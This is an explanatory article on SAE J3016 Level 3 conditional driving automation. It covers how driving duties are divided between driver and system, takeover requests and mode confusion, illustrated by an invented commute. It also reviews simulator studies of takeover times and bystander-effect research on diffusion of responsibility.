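# Diffusion of responsibility and mode confusion at SAE Level 3 conditional driving automation

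## The six levels of driving automation and a trip that uses three modes

In conditional driving automation, a car drives itself under set conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam. The person in the driver's seat does not have to watch the road but must take over when the system signals. This is Level 3 on the six-level scale in J3016, a document maintained by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Two problems come with it. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each party feels less duty to act because another party could act. Mode confusion occurs when the driver believes that the car is in one state but it is in another. Both concern who has to do what at a given moment, which is usually described in terms of the SAE levels.

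SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014. It took most of the scale from a 2013 report by the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added a top level for cars that can drive themselves everywhere. SAE International developed the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and published it in April 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chief change was clearer wording on the difference between Level 3 and Level 4.

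The 2021 edition of J3016 appears to be the latest as of December 2026, but a revision is in preparation and may change some of its definitions. A project page of the German standards body, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, records that the revision started on 8 August 2023 and lists the new text as a committee draft. The catalogue entry for J3016's ISO counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), still lists that text as published but marks it "to be revised", with a completion date for that stage of 30 October 2025.

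### The driving task and what can interrupt it

SAE International defines the dynamic driving task as the real-time work of operating a car in traffic. It has six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; monitoring the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination or route, so a navigation system that picks the route does not automate any part of it.

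For most purposes, the six parts reduce to two jobs. The first is steering and controlling speed, and the second is watching for objects and events and responding to them. The second is harder to automate. A Level 2 system does some of it, since it has to detect lane markings and the car in front to follow them, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to do the rest. At Level 3, the system does all of it.

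Only sustained performance of the driving task counts as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking acts briefly and doesn't change the driver's role, so a car with nothing else switched on is at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, even when used for hours, because it holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car.

Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 is designed for certain roads, speeds, weather and traffic, which SAE calls its operational design domain. One of SAE's examples is a feature for slow traffic on motorways with full access control, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no road works. All of these conditions must hold at once. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver judges whether using the feature is appropriate. Level 3 and Level 4 features must check the conditions themselves and prevent anyone from switching them on outside their domain.

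The limits of a system's operating conditions can be hard to see from the driver's seat. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines and meets a short stretch where they are obscured. The system keeps driving by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. A little later the lines disappear for longer, and the system signals the driver to take over. The system determines when the change in conditions is serious enough to require a takeover, and a person watching the road could not reliably predict this because the two stretches may look alike.

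That signal is the takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". A Level 3 system uses it to alert the person in the driver's seat that they should promptly resume driving, or stop the car safely if it is no longer fit to drive. The system issues the request when the car is about to leave its operating conditions or when it detects a relevant failure in itself. It then keeps driving for "at least several seconds". SAE gives no exact figure, and elsewhere asks only for enough time to respond appropriately.

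A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue, such as standing on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. A takeover does not have to end in one. If a jam feature reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle, the driver takes over, steers around the wreck and carries on. If a tyre bursts, the driver pulls over. At Level 3 the human decides whether to stop or continue, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach the stopped state without help.

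Some Level 3 features can pull onto a hard shoulder by themselves when one is free, but they are not Level 4 because they still depend on a human where there is no shoulder. If nobody answers the takeover request and the car merely brakes to a halt in its lane, SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as reaching a minimal risk condition. SAE notes that a car "may" have such a strategy and places it outside the scope of the levels. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) counts the unanswered request among the scale's well-known problems. The paper was based on SAE's 2018 edition, but the 2021 edition describes a possible stop in lane and requires nothing, so the gap largely remains.

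### The levels

The table condenses SAE's own summary of the levels. "System" means the driving automation while it is switched on.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who acts when the system cannot go on | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
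| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3, the system takes over the task of watching the road from the driver. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a chart for the general public from Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, states that at Levels 1 and 2 you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat no longer has any duties and becomes a passenger.

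Level 3 is the only level at which the system does all the driving but still requires a person. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user, who need not supervise the system but must remain receptive, meaning able to notice and act on a takeover request or an evident failure of the car. Fernández Llorca describes the driver at Level 3 as assisting the system, the reverse of Levels 1 and 2.

SAE treats the level numbers as labels rather than grades, so there is no Level 2.5, and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. An airport shuttle on a fenced track can be Level 4 with fairly simple technology, while a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather needs much more complex technology.

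The maker also assigns the level. SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could establish it conclusively, because the level expresses how the designers meant to divide the work. The roles in the table are therefore what people are expected to do, whether or not they do it. A person who has fallen asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the fallback-ready user, though no longer receptive, and a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver.

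### One car, several levels

A level describes the feature that is switched on, not the car. Fernández Llorca calls the belief that levels belong to cars a common misconception. The everyday phrase "a Level 3 car" encourages it, but can only mean a car that has a Level 3 feature among others. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that its owner can drive manually or with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature or Level 4 valet parking. Only one of these features is on at a time, even where they share much of their hardware and software.

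For the driver, then, the car has several modes. A mode is a state of the car in which a given control or event has a particular effect and the driver has particular duties. Letting go of the steering wheel is harmless in one mode and dangerous in another, and it is the same wheel. (The first edition of J3016 used "driving mode" for what are now the operating conditions. SAE has since advised against that usage as imprecise.)

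### An example commute

The driver in the following illustrative trip, Ines, and her car are invented. The car's traffic jam feature is based on an example from SAE International, a Level 3 feature for dense motorway traffic that needs a human driver again once the traffic clears.

The car has two features, each with its own button on the steering wheel. The Level 2 feature keeps the lane and the distance to the car in front at speeds up to 130 km/h. The Level 3 feature works only on motorways, in dense traffic, up to 60 km/h. When the driver responds to a takeover request, this car switches all automation off. Level 2 stays off until the driver presses its button again.

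**07:40, manual driving.** Ines leaves home and drives through town with nothing switched on. The whole driving task is hers.

**07:55, Level 2.** On the motorway, at 110 km/h, she presses the Level 2 button, and the car takes over steering and speed control. She must still supervise by watching the road and the system constantly and correcting the car without waiting for an alert. At 08:02, leftover markings from old road works draw the car towards the edge of its lane, and she steers it back. She received no alert, and a Level 2 system is not required to give one.

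**08:10, Level 3.** Traffic has slowed to 40 km/h. The display offers the jam feature, and Ines presses the second button, switching the car from Level 2 to Level 3. The change seems slight to her because the car was already steering and braking, but her duties are now quite different. She may stop watching the road, and she starts answering e-mail on the central screen. If the car in front brakes hard, the system has to respond. She must stay awake and in her seat, able to notice a takeover request or a failure as obvious as a burst tyre, and able to drive if either occurs.

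**08:31:00, takeover request.** The traffic jam clears. The feature's operating conditions are about to end, so it sounds a tone and turns on a red light in the steering wheel. The system is still driving, but Ines must now look up, take in the traffic and resume driving promptly. She takes six seconds, during which the car travels 100 metres at 60 km/h. If she had not reacted, this car would eventually have braked to a stop in its lane and turned on its hazard lights while the traffic around it sped up.

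**08:31:06, manual driving.** She grips the wheel and presses the accelerator, and Level 3 switches off. She again performs the whole driving task, as she did at 07:40.

But Ines assumes that with the jam over, the car has gone back to Level 2, the mode it was in before. At 08:31:20, doing about 80 km/h, she takes her foot off the accelerator and rests her hands on the wheel. She is watching the road, as Level 2 would require, but neither she nor the car is steering. If the car points one degree away from the direction of its lane, it moves sideways at roughly 0.4 metres per second and covers the 90 centimetres between its side and the lane marking in a little over two seconds. The car also begins to slow down, which the driver behind has no reason to expect.

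She sees the marking slide towards her, steers back, and drives the rest of the way to work by hand.

Ines's assumption was reasonable. J3016 classifies features but imposes no requirements on them, so another maker could design a car in which Level 2 does resume after a takeover. She could not have known from the level numbers alone which kind of car she was in.

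## Why the driver may stop supervising at Level 3, and what readiness still requires

The car had already been steering and braking for a quarter of an hour when Ines pressed the second button at 08:10. She could then turn to her e-mail because the system now had to respond to unexpected events as well. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, gave two examples in a 2021 interview with SAE International: another car cuts in, or something falls off the truck ahead. At Level 3 the system handles such events, which a Level 2 driver must be ready to handle with or without notice.

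### Why the duty to supervise ends

SAE International defines supervising a Level 2 feature as monitoring its performance, responding when it acts inappropriately, and completing the rest of the driving task. The driver has to do this because a Level 2 system recognises only some events. If it does not recognise a pallet on the road as an obstacle, it cannot warn the driver, so the absence of a warning does not show that the road is clear.

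A Level 3 system must detect and respond to everything that matters for driving within its operating conditions. It must also monitor its own performance and issue a takeover request in good time if it cannot continue. If the system works as its maker intends, a human supervisor would add nothing.

The level of automation does not depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Wendling classed Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free motorway system, as Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong. A camera therefore checks that the driver is facing the road.

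SAE International counts responding to safety-critical and time-critical events as part of a Level 3 system's normal operation, and Wendling said that handing the driving task to a person in the middle of such an event "doesn't make sense". The car has to get through the emergency before handing over. On this view, a Level 3 takeover should normally begin with the car still under control and a few seconds to spare.

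American carmakers interpret the division of work in the same way. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a leaflet from their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, states that the human driver has "no obligation to monitor the driving environment" or to supervise the feature while it is on. The leaflet mentions e-mail, texting, reading and video as activities some makers may allow.

Supervising means being responsible for finding problems, which is not quite the same as keeping one's eyes on the road. People driving ordinary cars look away briefly to read a sign or tune the radio, and SAE International accepts that they are still monitoring. Someone at Level 3 may look through the windscreen for the whole journey without supervising anything.

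### Receptivity

At Level 3 the driver does not have to watch for problems but must be able to notice a signal that one has occurred. SAE International calls this receptivity and defines it as an aspect of consciousness, the ability to focus one's attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. It gives the examples of a fire alarm and a ringing telephone, which people notice without having monitored them. By contrast, a driver using Level 1 adaptive cruise control must watch both the traffic and the gap to the car in front, rather than wait for an alert.

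The fire alarm comparison fits noticing a takeover request better than it fits responding to one. Someone who hears a fire alarm usually only has to leave by a familiar route, while someone who hears a takeover request has to work out a traffic situation and drive in it within seconds. SAE addresses the response by requiring the fallback-ready user to be qualified and able to operate the car and, if inside it, to be in the driver's seat.

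A car can break in ways that the system does not monitor, so takeover requests do not cover every failure. SAE International therefore expects the user to notice evident vehicle failures, such as a broken suspension component, without a request. The word "evident" limits this duty considerably. The user need not notice if the glass falls out of the left door mirror on a flowing motorway, because the loss is not apparent from the driver's seat and does not impair the system's driving.

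This exception is also why a Level 3 system must give up the driving task when the user asks for it. If only the user can detect a broken suspension, the user must be able to act on it.

Level 4 removes both duties, since the system must provide the fallback itself. A Level 4 motorway feature may sound a tone before the motorway ends, but SAE International does not count this as a takeover request because safety does not depend on a response. If the passenger sleeps through the tone, the system parks the car. A Level 4 system may also delay handing over control, for instance in a tight bend or in a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver.

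### Hard cases

Under SAE J3016, a fallback-ready user is by definition receptive, yet someone who falls asleep keeps the role. The car then runs without the backup its design assumes, though it is still classed as Level 3. A sleeping user is clearly not receptive, but J3016 gives no threshold for someone who is drowsy, wearing headphones or absorbed in a film.

If a front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic, the car pulls hard to one side. The user should feel this, take over without a request from the car, and steer onto the hard shoulder. The human then has to act in something close to an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with Wendling's principle that the car should manage emergencies before handing over.

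Responsibility for noticing a slower fault is harder to assign. SAE International describes a sticking brake caliper that makes the car pull slightly to the left whenever it brakes. A Level 2 driver sees the car drifting and corrects it, while a Level 4 system detects the drift itself and slows down until it can stop. SAE offers no Level 3 version. A Level 3 user reading e-mail would probably not feel the pull, particularly if the steering compensated for it, and a fault that nobody could feel is hardly evident. Under J3016's wording, then, the user has done nothing wrong, and no one clearly has the task of noticing the fault.

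At Level 3, the system is responsible for responding to traffic events, including an ambulance approaching from behind. The ambulance's siren is neither a takeover request nor a vehicle failure, so J3016 does not require the user to respond to it, however loud it is. The system must make way or ask the user to do so. In a related example from SAE International, the system issues a takeover request when emergency crews are diverting traffic off a motorway after a crash. National traffic law may demand more of the user than J3016 does.

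Suppose Ines looks up and sees a ladder in her lane. J3016 would require her to act at Level 2 but not at Level 3, where she may still take over because the system must release control when she asks. The standard doesn't help her decide whether to do so. She may not be able to tell whether the system has detected the ladder and is about to brake, or has missed it. If she grabs the wheel after ten minutes of e-mail, she could turn a controlled stop into a collision with the car beside her. Waiting is consistent with her role, though few people would be comfortable relying on that defence after a crash.

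A user who ignores a Level 3 system's request to take over is at fault, but the car is still moving. The system switches off "an appropriate time" after the request, in SAE's words, and J3016 does not require anyone to have taken over first. The car may then stop in its lane under a failure mitigation strategy, which is optional. SAE added a definition of this strategy only in 2021, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

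### Disputes over the definition

Critics of the 2016 edition of J3016 turned the ignored request into a small calculation. They compared a system that switches off after a fixed number of seconds, whatever the driver does, with one that switches off only once the driver is driving and otherwise tries to bring the car to a stop. Let *p* be the probability that the driver resumes in time and *a* the benefit when that happens. Let *b* be the benefit when the system deals with the situation itself, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody is driving. The expected values are:

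- switching off regardless: *ap* − *c*(1 − *p*)
- switching off only after a takeover: *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

The second exceeds the first by (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p*). This difference is positive whenever drivers sometimes fail to respond and an automatic stop is better than no driver. The critics also considered a button that would let drivers who did not feel able to take over refuse the request instead of letting the time run out. If a driver refuses with probability *v*, the button adds (*b* + *c*)*v* to the value of the system that otherwise switches off whether or not the driver is ready.

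They argued that the better system fits neither Level 3 nor Level 4. It relies on the human first and acts itself if the human fails, whereas Level 3 assigns the fallback to the human and Level 4 does not rely on the human at all. They concluded that a level was missing, and proposed either restoring High Automation, a very similar level in the 2014 edition of J3016, or rewriting Level 3 to include the automatic stop.

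The mathematics is sound, but the result comes almost directly from the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that *p* is the same for both systems, because drivers who know that the car will stop by itself may answer fewer requests. With the invented values *a* = 10, *b* = 5, *c* = 100 and *p* = 0.95, the system that switches off regardless scores 4.5 and the one that stops the car scores 9.75. The second system would score 5 even if nobody answered its requests. If *c* is only 20, however, the first system scores 8.5, and the second scores less than that once fewer than 70% of its drivers respond. The case for an automatic stop therefore rests mainly on how bad it is for a car to have no driver, which on a motorway is very bad.

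The argument is weaker as an objection to J3016, because the document classifies systems and does not prescribe them. A maker can add an automatic stop to a Level 3 system. SAE moved some way towards the critics in 2021, and Autonomous Vehicle International listed "the possibility of some automated fallback" at Level 3 among the notable changes. *Deriving Architectural Requirements for SAE J3016 TM Level 3 System* (2025), a paper on functional safety, lists the ability to keep driving after a fault and to start a manoeuvre that minimises risk among the needs of a safe design, though the definition of Level 3 still requires neither.

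#### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on who must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and that term is itself ambiguous. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society asks whether a car standing in a live traffic lane can ever qualify. J3016 allows the answer to vary with the kind of failure, the operating conditions and the surroundings. The essay tests this on three breakdowns of a Level 4 car:

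- The driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, and the car cannot physically reach the hard shoulder.
- A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for every vehicle.
- A collision with a deer destroys important sensors, and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear.

The car stops in its lane in all three cases. With the snapped driveshaft and the blocked road, no driving system could have done better. After the deer strike, a system with working sensors could have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even if it did the best it still could. The essay proposes the term *attainable* minimal risk condition for the best this system can manage in its present state, and *expected* minimal risk condition for what the rest of the car and the road would allow, whatever the state of the driving system.

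According to the essay, Level 3 would disappear as a separate category without that distinction. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop the system can achieve, then any system that reliably stops also reliably achieves a minimal risk condition, which is what defines Level 4. A traffic-jam feature that can only halt in its lane would count as Level 4 because that is the only stop it can achieve.

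SAE's partial answer is to attribute the stop in lane after an ignored request to the vehicle rather than the driving system, so the stop does not count as a minimal risk condition. But the level then depends on which component performs the stop, and the vehicle and the driving system may share the same hardware. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay acknowledges a similar weakness in its own proposal, since it is unclear whether a brake actuator belongs to the driving system. The essay's standard is still more useful to a person in the driver's seat, who needs to know where the car will stop more than which computer stops it.

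The level that critics say is missing has the same ambiguity about where the car may stop. Many Level 3 cars with a failure mitigation strategy already provide it if stopping in a live lane is good enough, but a system that must reach the hard shoulder is close to Level 4.

#### Readiness and the bright line

In *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3*, Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023) object that SAE's terminology does not consider the human factors involved in a safe transition. They see the challenge as keeping the fallback-ready user aware of the driving situation, a kind of readiness that J3016 does not define.

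The text of J3016 supports them. It defines a fallback-ready user as someone able to drive and receptive to a request, and a receptive person as someone who can respond appropriately to a stimulus. Readiness is therefore defined circularly, as the ability to do what a ready person is needed for. J3016 contains no measure of alertness, no limit on how absorbing another activity may be and no deadline for understanding the traffic. It also does not require the user to know anything about the surroundings before the request arrives. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, still repeats SAE's definition as the current consensus.

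Wendling defended the scale as a convention. "It could be other than it is," she told SAE International, but it is comprehensive and coherent, and it gives people the words they need to argue about it. Her committee wanted a "very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5, so she dismissed the marketing term "Level 2-Plus." If the driver must keep watching because the car sometimes makes mistakes, the car is Level 2, and its maker cannot sell it as performing the whole driving task.

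Her argument about supervision is the stronger one. Nobody could consistently follow an instruction to "watch the road a little", and a maker could use it to blame the driver for almost anything. But the clear line settles only that the person may stop watching. Drawing it more firmly does not answer Gerber and colleagues' question about what state the person must be in afterwards. A definition might not be able to answer that question at all, because the answer depends partly on how quickly people can return to driving.

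### Whether someone who is not watching can take over in time

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action on the wheel or pedals. According to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, mostly towards the short end, with a long tail of slower ones. At 100 km/h, a car covers 19 metres in the shortest of those times and 550 metres in the longest.

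Liang and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers on the road, reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with much better times of between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These times are probably a poor guide to how fast Level 3 customers would react, because manufacturers' records of this kind generally come from test cars, whose drivers have to supervise the system and intervene when necessary. If these records do too, the times are those of trained supervisors who were already watching.

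A driver can also respond quickly without being ready to drive. A startled driver may grab the wheel within a second without checking the mirror. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, cite earlier experiments in which faster responses came with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. The driver has to notice the request, work out the situation, choose a manoeuvre, act and then steady the car. Takeover time covers only the period up to the first action, when the driver may not yet understand the traffic and often still has most of the manoeuvre to do.

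#### Seven seconds in a simulator

Liang and colleagues studied what happens after the first action. In a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people travelled along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation came on, the car beeped three times and displayed a message asking the driver to take over. A crash blocked the lane about 194 metres ahead, seven seconds away at that speed, and the driver had to move into the left lane to avoid it.

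Until the request, the participants did a memory task. They watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when its position matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Each person experienced all nine combinations of three task difficulties and three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 other vehicles per kilometre). Because the task kept them occupied while the car drove, the set-up resembles Level 3 use more closely than experiments in which people watch the road.

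No one crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt less satisfied, more at risk and more pressed for time. A harder memory task brought drivers closer to a collision and raised their sense of risk, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or how sharply they steered. The researchers analysed each person's nine takeovers as if they came from different people, so the exact significance levels should be read with some caution, though the effect of traffic is large enough that this is unlikely to matter there.

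The researchers then looked at the time left after the driver's first action, which they call the takeover buffer. A driver who acted after two of the seven seconds had a buffer of five. Takeovers with buffers of five to six seconds went best, both in the drivers' opinion and on objective measures, so the researchers concluded that this is about the right buffer to provide.

Their design supports a narrower conclusion. Everyone had the same seven-second warning, so only drivers who reacted quickly had a long buffer. The study therefore compared fast and slow reactions, and people who react quickly may simply be better at taking over. The researchers would have had to vary the warning time to learn how a longer warning affects slow drivers.

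Liang and colleagues asked participants how much warning they would have liked. Across groups of drivers with similar takeover times, the preferred warning in seconds was close to 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14. By this formula, drivers who first acted after one second wanted about seven seconds of warning, and those who took four seconds wanted about 9.6. The researchers propose that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 5.3 to 6.35 seconds. This rule matched participants' preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with 13% less average error, but no one in this research has driven with it yet.

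Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over, as does UN Regulation 157. More time is not necessarily better. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment with two-stage warnings in which a nine-second interval led drivers to pay more attention to their other task, while seven seconds gave them enough awareness of the situation. They also cite an experiment in which drivers steered less steadily in dense traffic, whether they had seven seconds or ten.

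#### Drivers who were watching the road

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from the driver's first input, which could be as little as one degree of steering, until the driver had stopped before the hazard, changed lanes or passed it. Most studies stop timing at the first input. The 38 participants each faced six takeovers in a simulator, where the hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a stationary crashed vehicle. Before each takeover, they held a conversation, did an auditory memory task or did nothing.

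The kind of hazard had the largest effect on how people handled the car, and the additional tasks had smaller effects. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians than for crashed vehicles. Some of that difference may arise because a driver can steer around a crashed vehicle but may have to wait for a pedestrian. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once per second, which is coarse for manoeuvres that may last a few seconds.

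The more serious limitation for Level 3 is that the tasks, conversation and listening, leave the eyes free. Azimi and colleagues also frame the experiment around drivers who must monitor the automation. The small effect of the tasks is therefore weak evidence about someone reading a screen.

Wang and colleagues set out to study Level 3, yet they also had their participants monitor the road. To study passive fatigue, they had the 18 participants sit through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with no other task. An audible takeover request followed, in some trials with a puff of peppermint released at the same time or three seconds earlier. The researchers do not claim that any version of the warning works better, because technical interruptions left only 33 of the 54 planned takeovers usable and each version was tested in a different driving scenario. Participants reported smelling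 the peppermint in 8 of 13 cases when it was released with the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when it was released earlier.

Even researchers who work on Level 3 can overlook that it removes the driver's duty to supervise. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe the Level 3 driver's role as "supervisory monitoring", which is the Level 2 role under J3016.

Their experiment included a long, dull drive, whereas the automation in the Delft study ran for a minute at most before each request. Fatigue probably matters. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which tired drivers given five seconds' warning braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. Neither experiment tested a driver in the position of Ines, who had been answering e-mail for 21 minutes when the tone sounded. The Delft participants were occupied only briefly, and those who drove for 20 minutes were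 watching the road.

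## How responsibility becomes diffuse between driver and system

A driver who can take over in time must also realise that it is up to her. If Ines looks up from her e-mail and sees brake lights ahead, she may leave the braking to the car. At Level 3 she is usually right to, but it is dangerous when she is wrong or cannot tell whether she needs to brake. Researchers often describe this as a problem of responsibility, a word with several meanings.

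### Task responsibility, liability and blame

Suppose Ines's car, with Level 3 on, fails to brake for a stationary van and hits it. Task responsibility is the duty to perform a given part of the driving task at a given moment. Here it lay with the system, which had to detect the van and brake. Legal liability is the obligation to pay damages or face a penalty, and depending on the country it may fall on the maker, the owner or Ines. Blame is other people's judgement of those involved, sometimes made without knowing the law or what Level 3 means. Ines's neighbours might still blame her for not looking, even if the system had the task and an insurer pays for the damage.

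Courts and neighbours reach their verdicts after the crash. During the trip, Ines needs to know who has which task.

A driver's beliefs about who is responsible may differ from the rules. *Who's in charge?* (Erhardsson and Lidander, 2020), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, separates objective responsibility, which comes from the law and the driver's manual, from subjective responsibility, which is what the driver feels responsible for. It leaves aside causal responsibility, which belongs to whoever or whatever brought an event about. The distinction is useful, though "objective" combines two sources that can conflict.

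### Darley and Latané's experiment

Darley and Latané (1968) ran the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to explain why witnesses to an emergency sometimes do nothing. They invited 72 psychology students to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room and heard recordings presented as other participants. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, asked for help and choked.

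Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing about the seizure. The researchers measured how long each student took to leave the room and report it, and stopped waiting after six minutes. They varied how many other people the student believed were listening. The last column of the table applies a formula from their paper to their results.

| People who could hear the seizure, including the student | Students who reported it before it ended | Average time | Chance that at least one listener reports it before it ends |
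|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

If each of *n* listeners reports with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For five listeners with *P* = 0.31, this is 1 − 0.69<sup>5</sup>, or about 84%. The victim's chances therefore hardly depended on the number of listeners by the end of the seizure, but they did early on. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had reported the seizure about half the time, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so. A delay of that size would be more serious for a driver, who may have only ten seconds to answer a takeover request.

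Darley and Latané offer three explanations for why bystanders may not help. The duty to help is shared among several people, the blame for not helping is also shared, and each person can assume that someone else has already acted. In a Level 3 car, that last assumption is normally correct because the system is handling the traffic.

The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. The researchers thought they were still deciding whether to act. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. This raises a problem for research on drivers, much of which consists of asking them how responsible they feel.

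Two details weaken the experiment as a model of a car. A car has one driver and one system, so the relevant comparison is between one listener and two, and those groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they reported the seizure. In another version, students believed that the second listener was a premedical student who had worked on emergency wards, and all of them reported the seizure, although there were only five. Having a more capable partner did not make them hold back, but reporting a seizure, unlike driving, takes no skill.

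#### Later findings

A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, calls the bystander effect one of the most replicated findings in the social sciences. In a recent study, grateful people were more helpful, but they still helped less when more potential helpers were present (Dolan, 2026, *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect*).

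Danger seems to weaken the bystander effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The bystander-effect*, reviewed studies of both dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies, but later summaries of the meta-analytic evidence disagree about how much danger weakens the effect. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and may even reverse, while *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports only that it is less pronounced when a situation seems dangerous.

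Outside the laboratory, security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa recorded bystanders intervening in just over 90% of incidents of public aggression, according to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*. This is compatible with diffusion of responsibility, because a crowd can still be likely to help when each person in it is unlikely to. If ten people are watching and each has a one-in-five chance of stepping in, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will.

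Darley and Latané measured what people did and inferred that their sense of duty had weakened. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* measured that sense directly, using written scenarios with 1,558 people. Those who imagined being the only witness rated the bystander's responsibility at 5.45 on average, against 5.14 for those who imagined others present. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their stated willingness to call the police.

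### Transfer, sharing and gaps

Diffusion describes how strongly people feel a duty. It does not settle where the duty lies, and three other terms are needed for that.

In a *transfer*, one party hands a duty to another. When Ines pressed the Level 3 button at 08:10, the duty to watch the road passed from her to the system. She was right to stop feeling that she had to watch, so this was not diffusion.

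When responsibility is *shared*, two parties have the same duty at once. A learner driver and an instructor with a second brake pedal must both stop the car at a red light. If the instructor brakes late because the learner might brake first, the instructor's sense of duty has become diffuse, though the duty itself is unchanged.

A *responsibility gap* exists where nobody can fairly be held to a duty. A sticking brake caliper comes close to creating one, because a Level 3 user would probably not feel it.

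A responsibility gap and a bad case of diffusion look the same from outside because nobody acts in either, but they need different remedies. Assigning the duty to someone can close a gap. If the driver already has the duty but doesn't feel it, restating it in the manual will not help much.

### Whether a machine can be the other party

In the strict sense, diffusion of responsibility means that each party feels less bound to act because the other could. This cannot happen between a person and a driving system. The system has no sense of duty that could weaken, and it does not brake later because a driver is present. The person, however, can still do less because the system could act. Two lines of research bear on this one-sided version, one on people's feeling of control and the other on their effort.

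#### Feeling less in control

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), 30 people played a game with an inflating balloon. Players lost points whenever they stopped the balloon. They lost fewer the longer they waited, but lost the most if it burst. In half the rounds, a small robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon, in which case the player lost no points. After each round, players rated their control over the number of points lost on a scale from 1 to 8.

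When players stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.23 on average if the robot could have acted but didn't, and at 6.50 if they were alone. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the robot with an old air pump that sometimes broke down, sparing the player the loss. The ratings were 5.72 with the old pump and 5.82 with a new one, not a significant difference. In a third experiment, with 26 people in the analysis, ratings dropped similarly whether the partner was the robot or a human.

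Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control beside something they take to have intentions. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that people feel less in control. They did not compare the robot and the pump in one experiment, and players' opinions of how lifelike or intelligent the robot was did not predict how much control they felt. Nobody knows whether drivers treat a Level 3 car more like the robot or more like the pump.

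*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) found the drop with a human partner regardless of how many points players had lost, so it is apparently not just an excuse for bad results. It also didn't make people play worse. In the first Cozmo experiment, players who stopped the balloon lost slightly fewer points when the robot was there.

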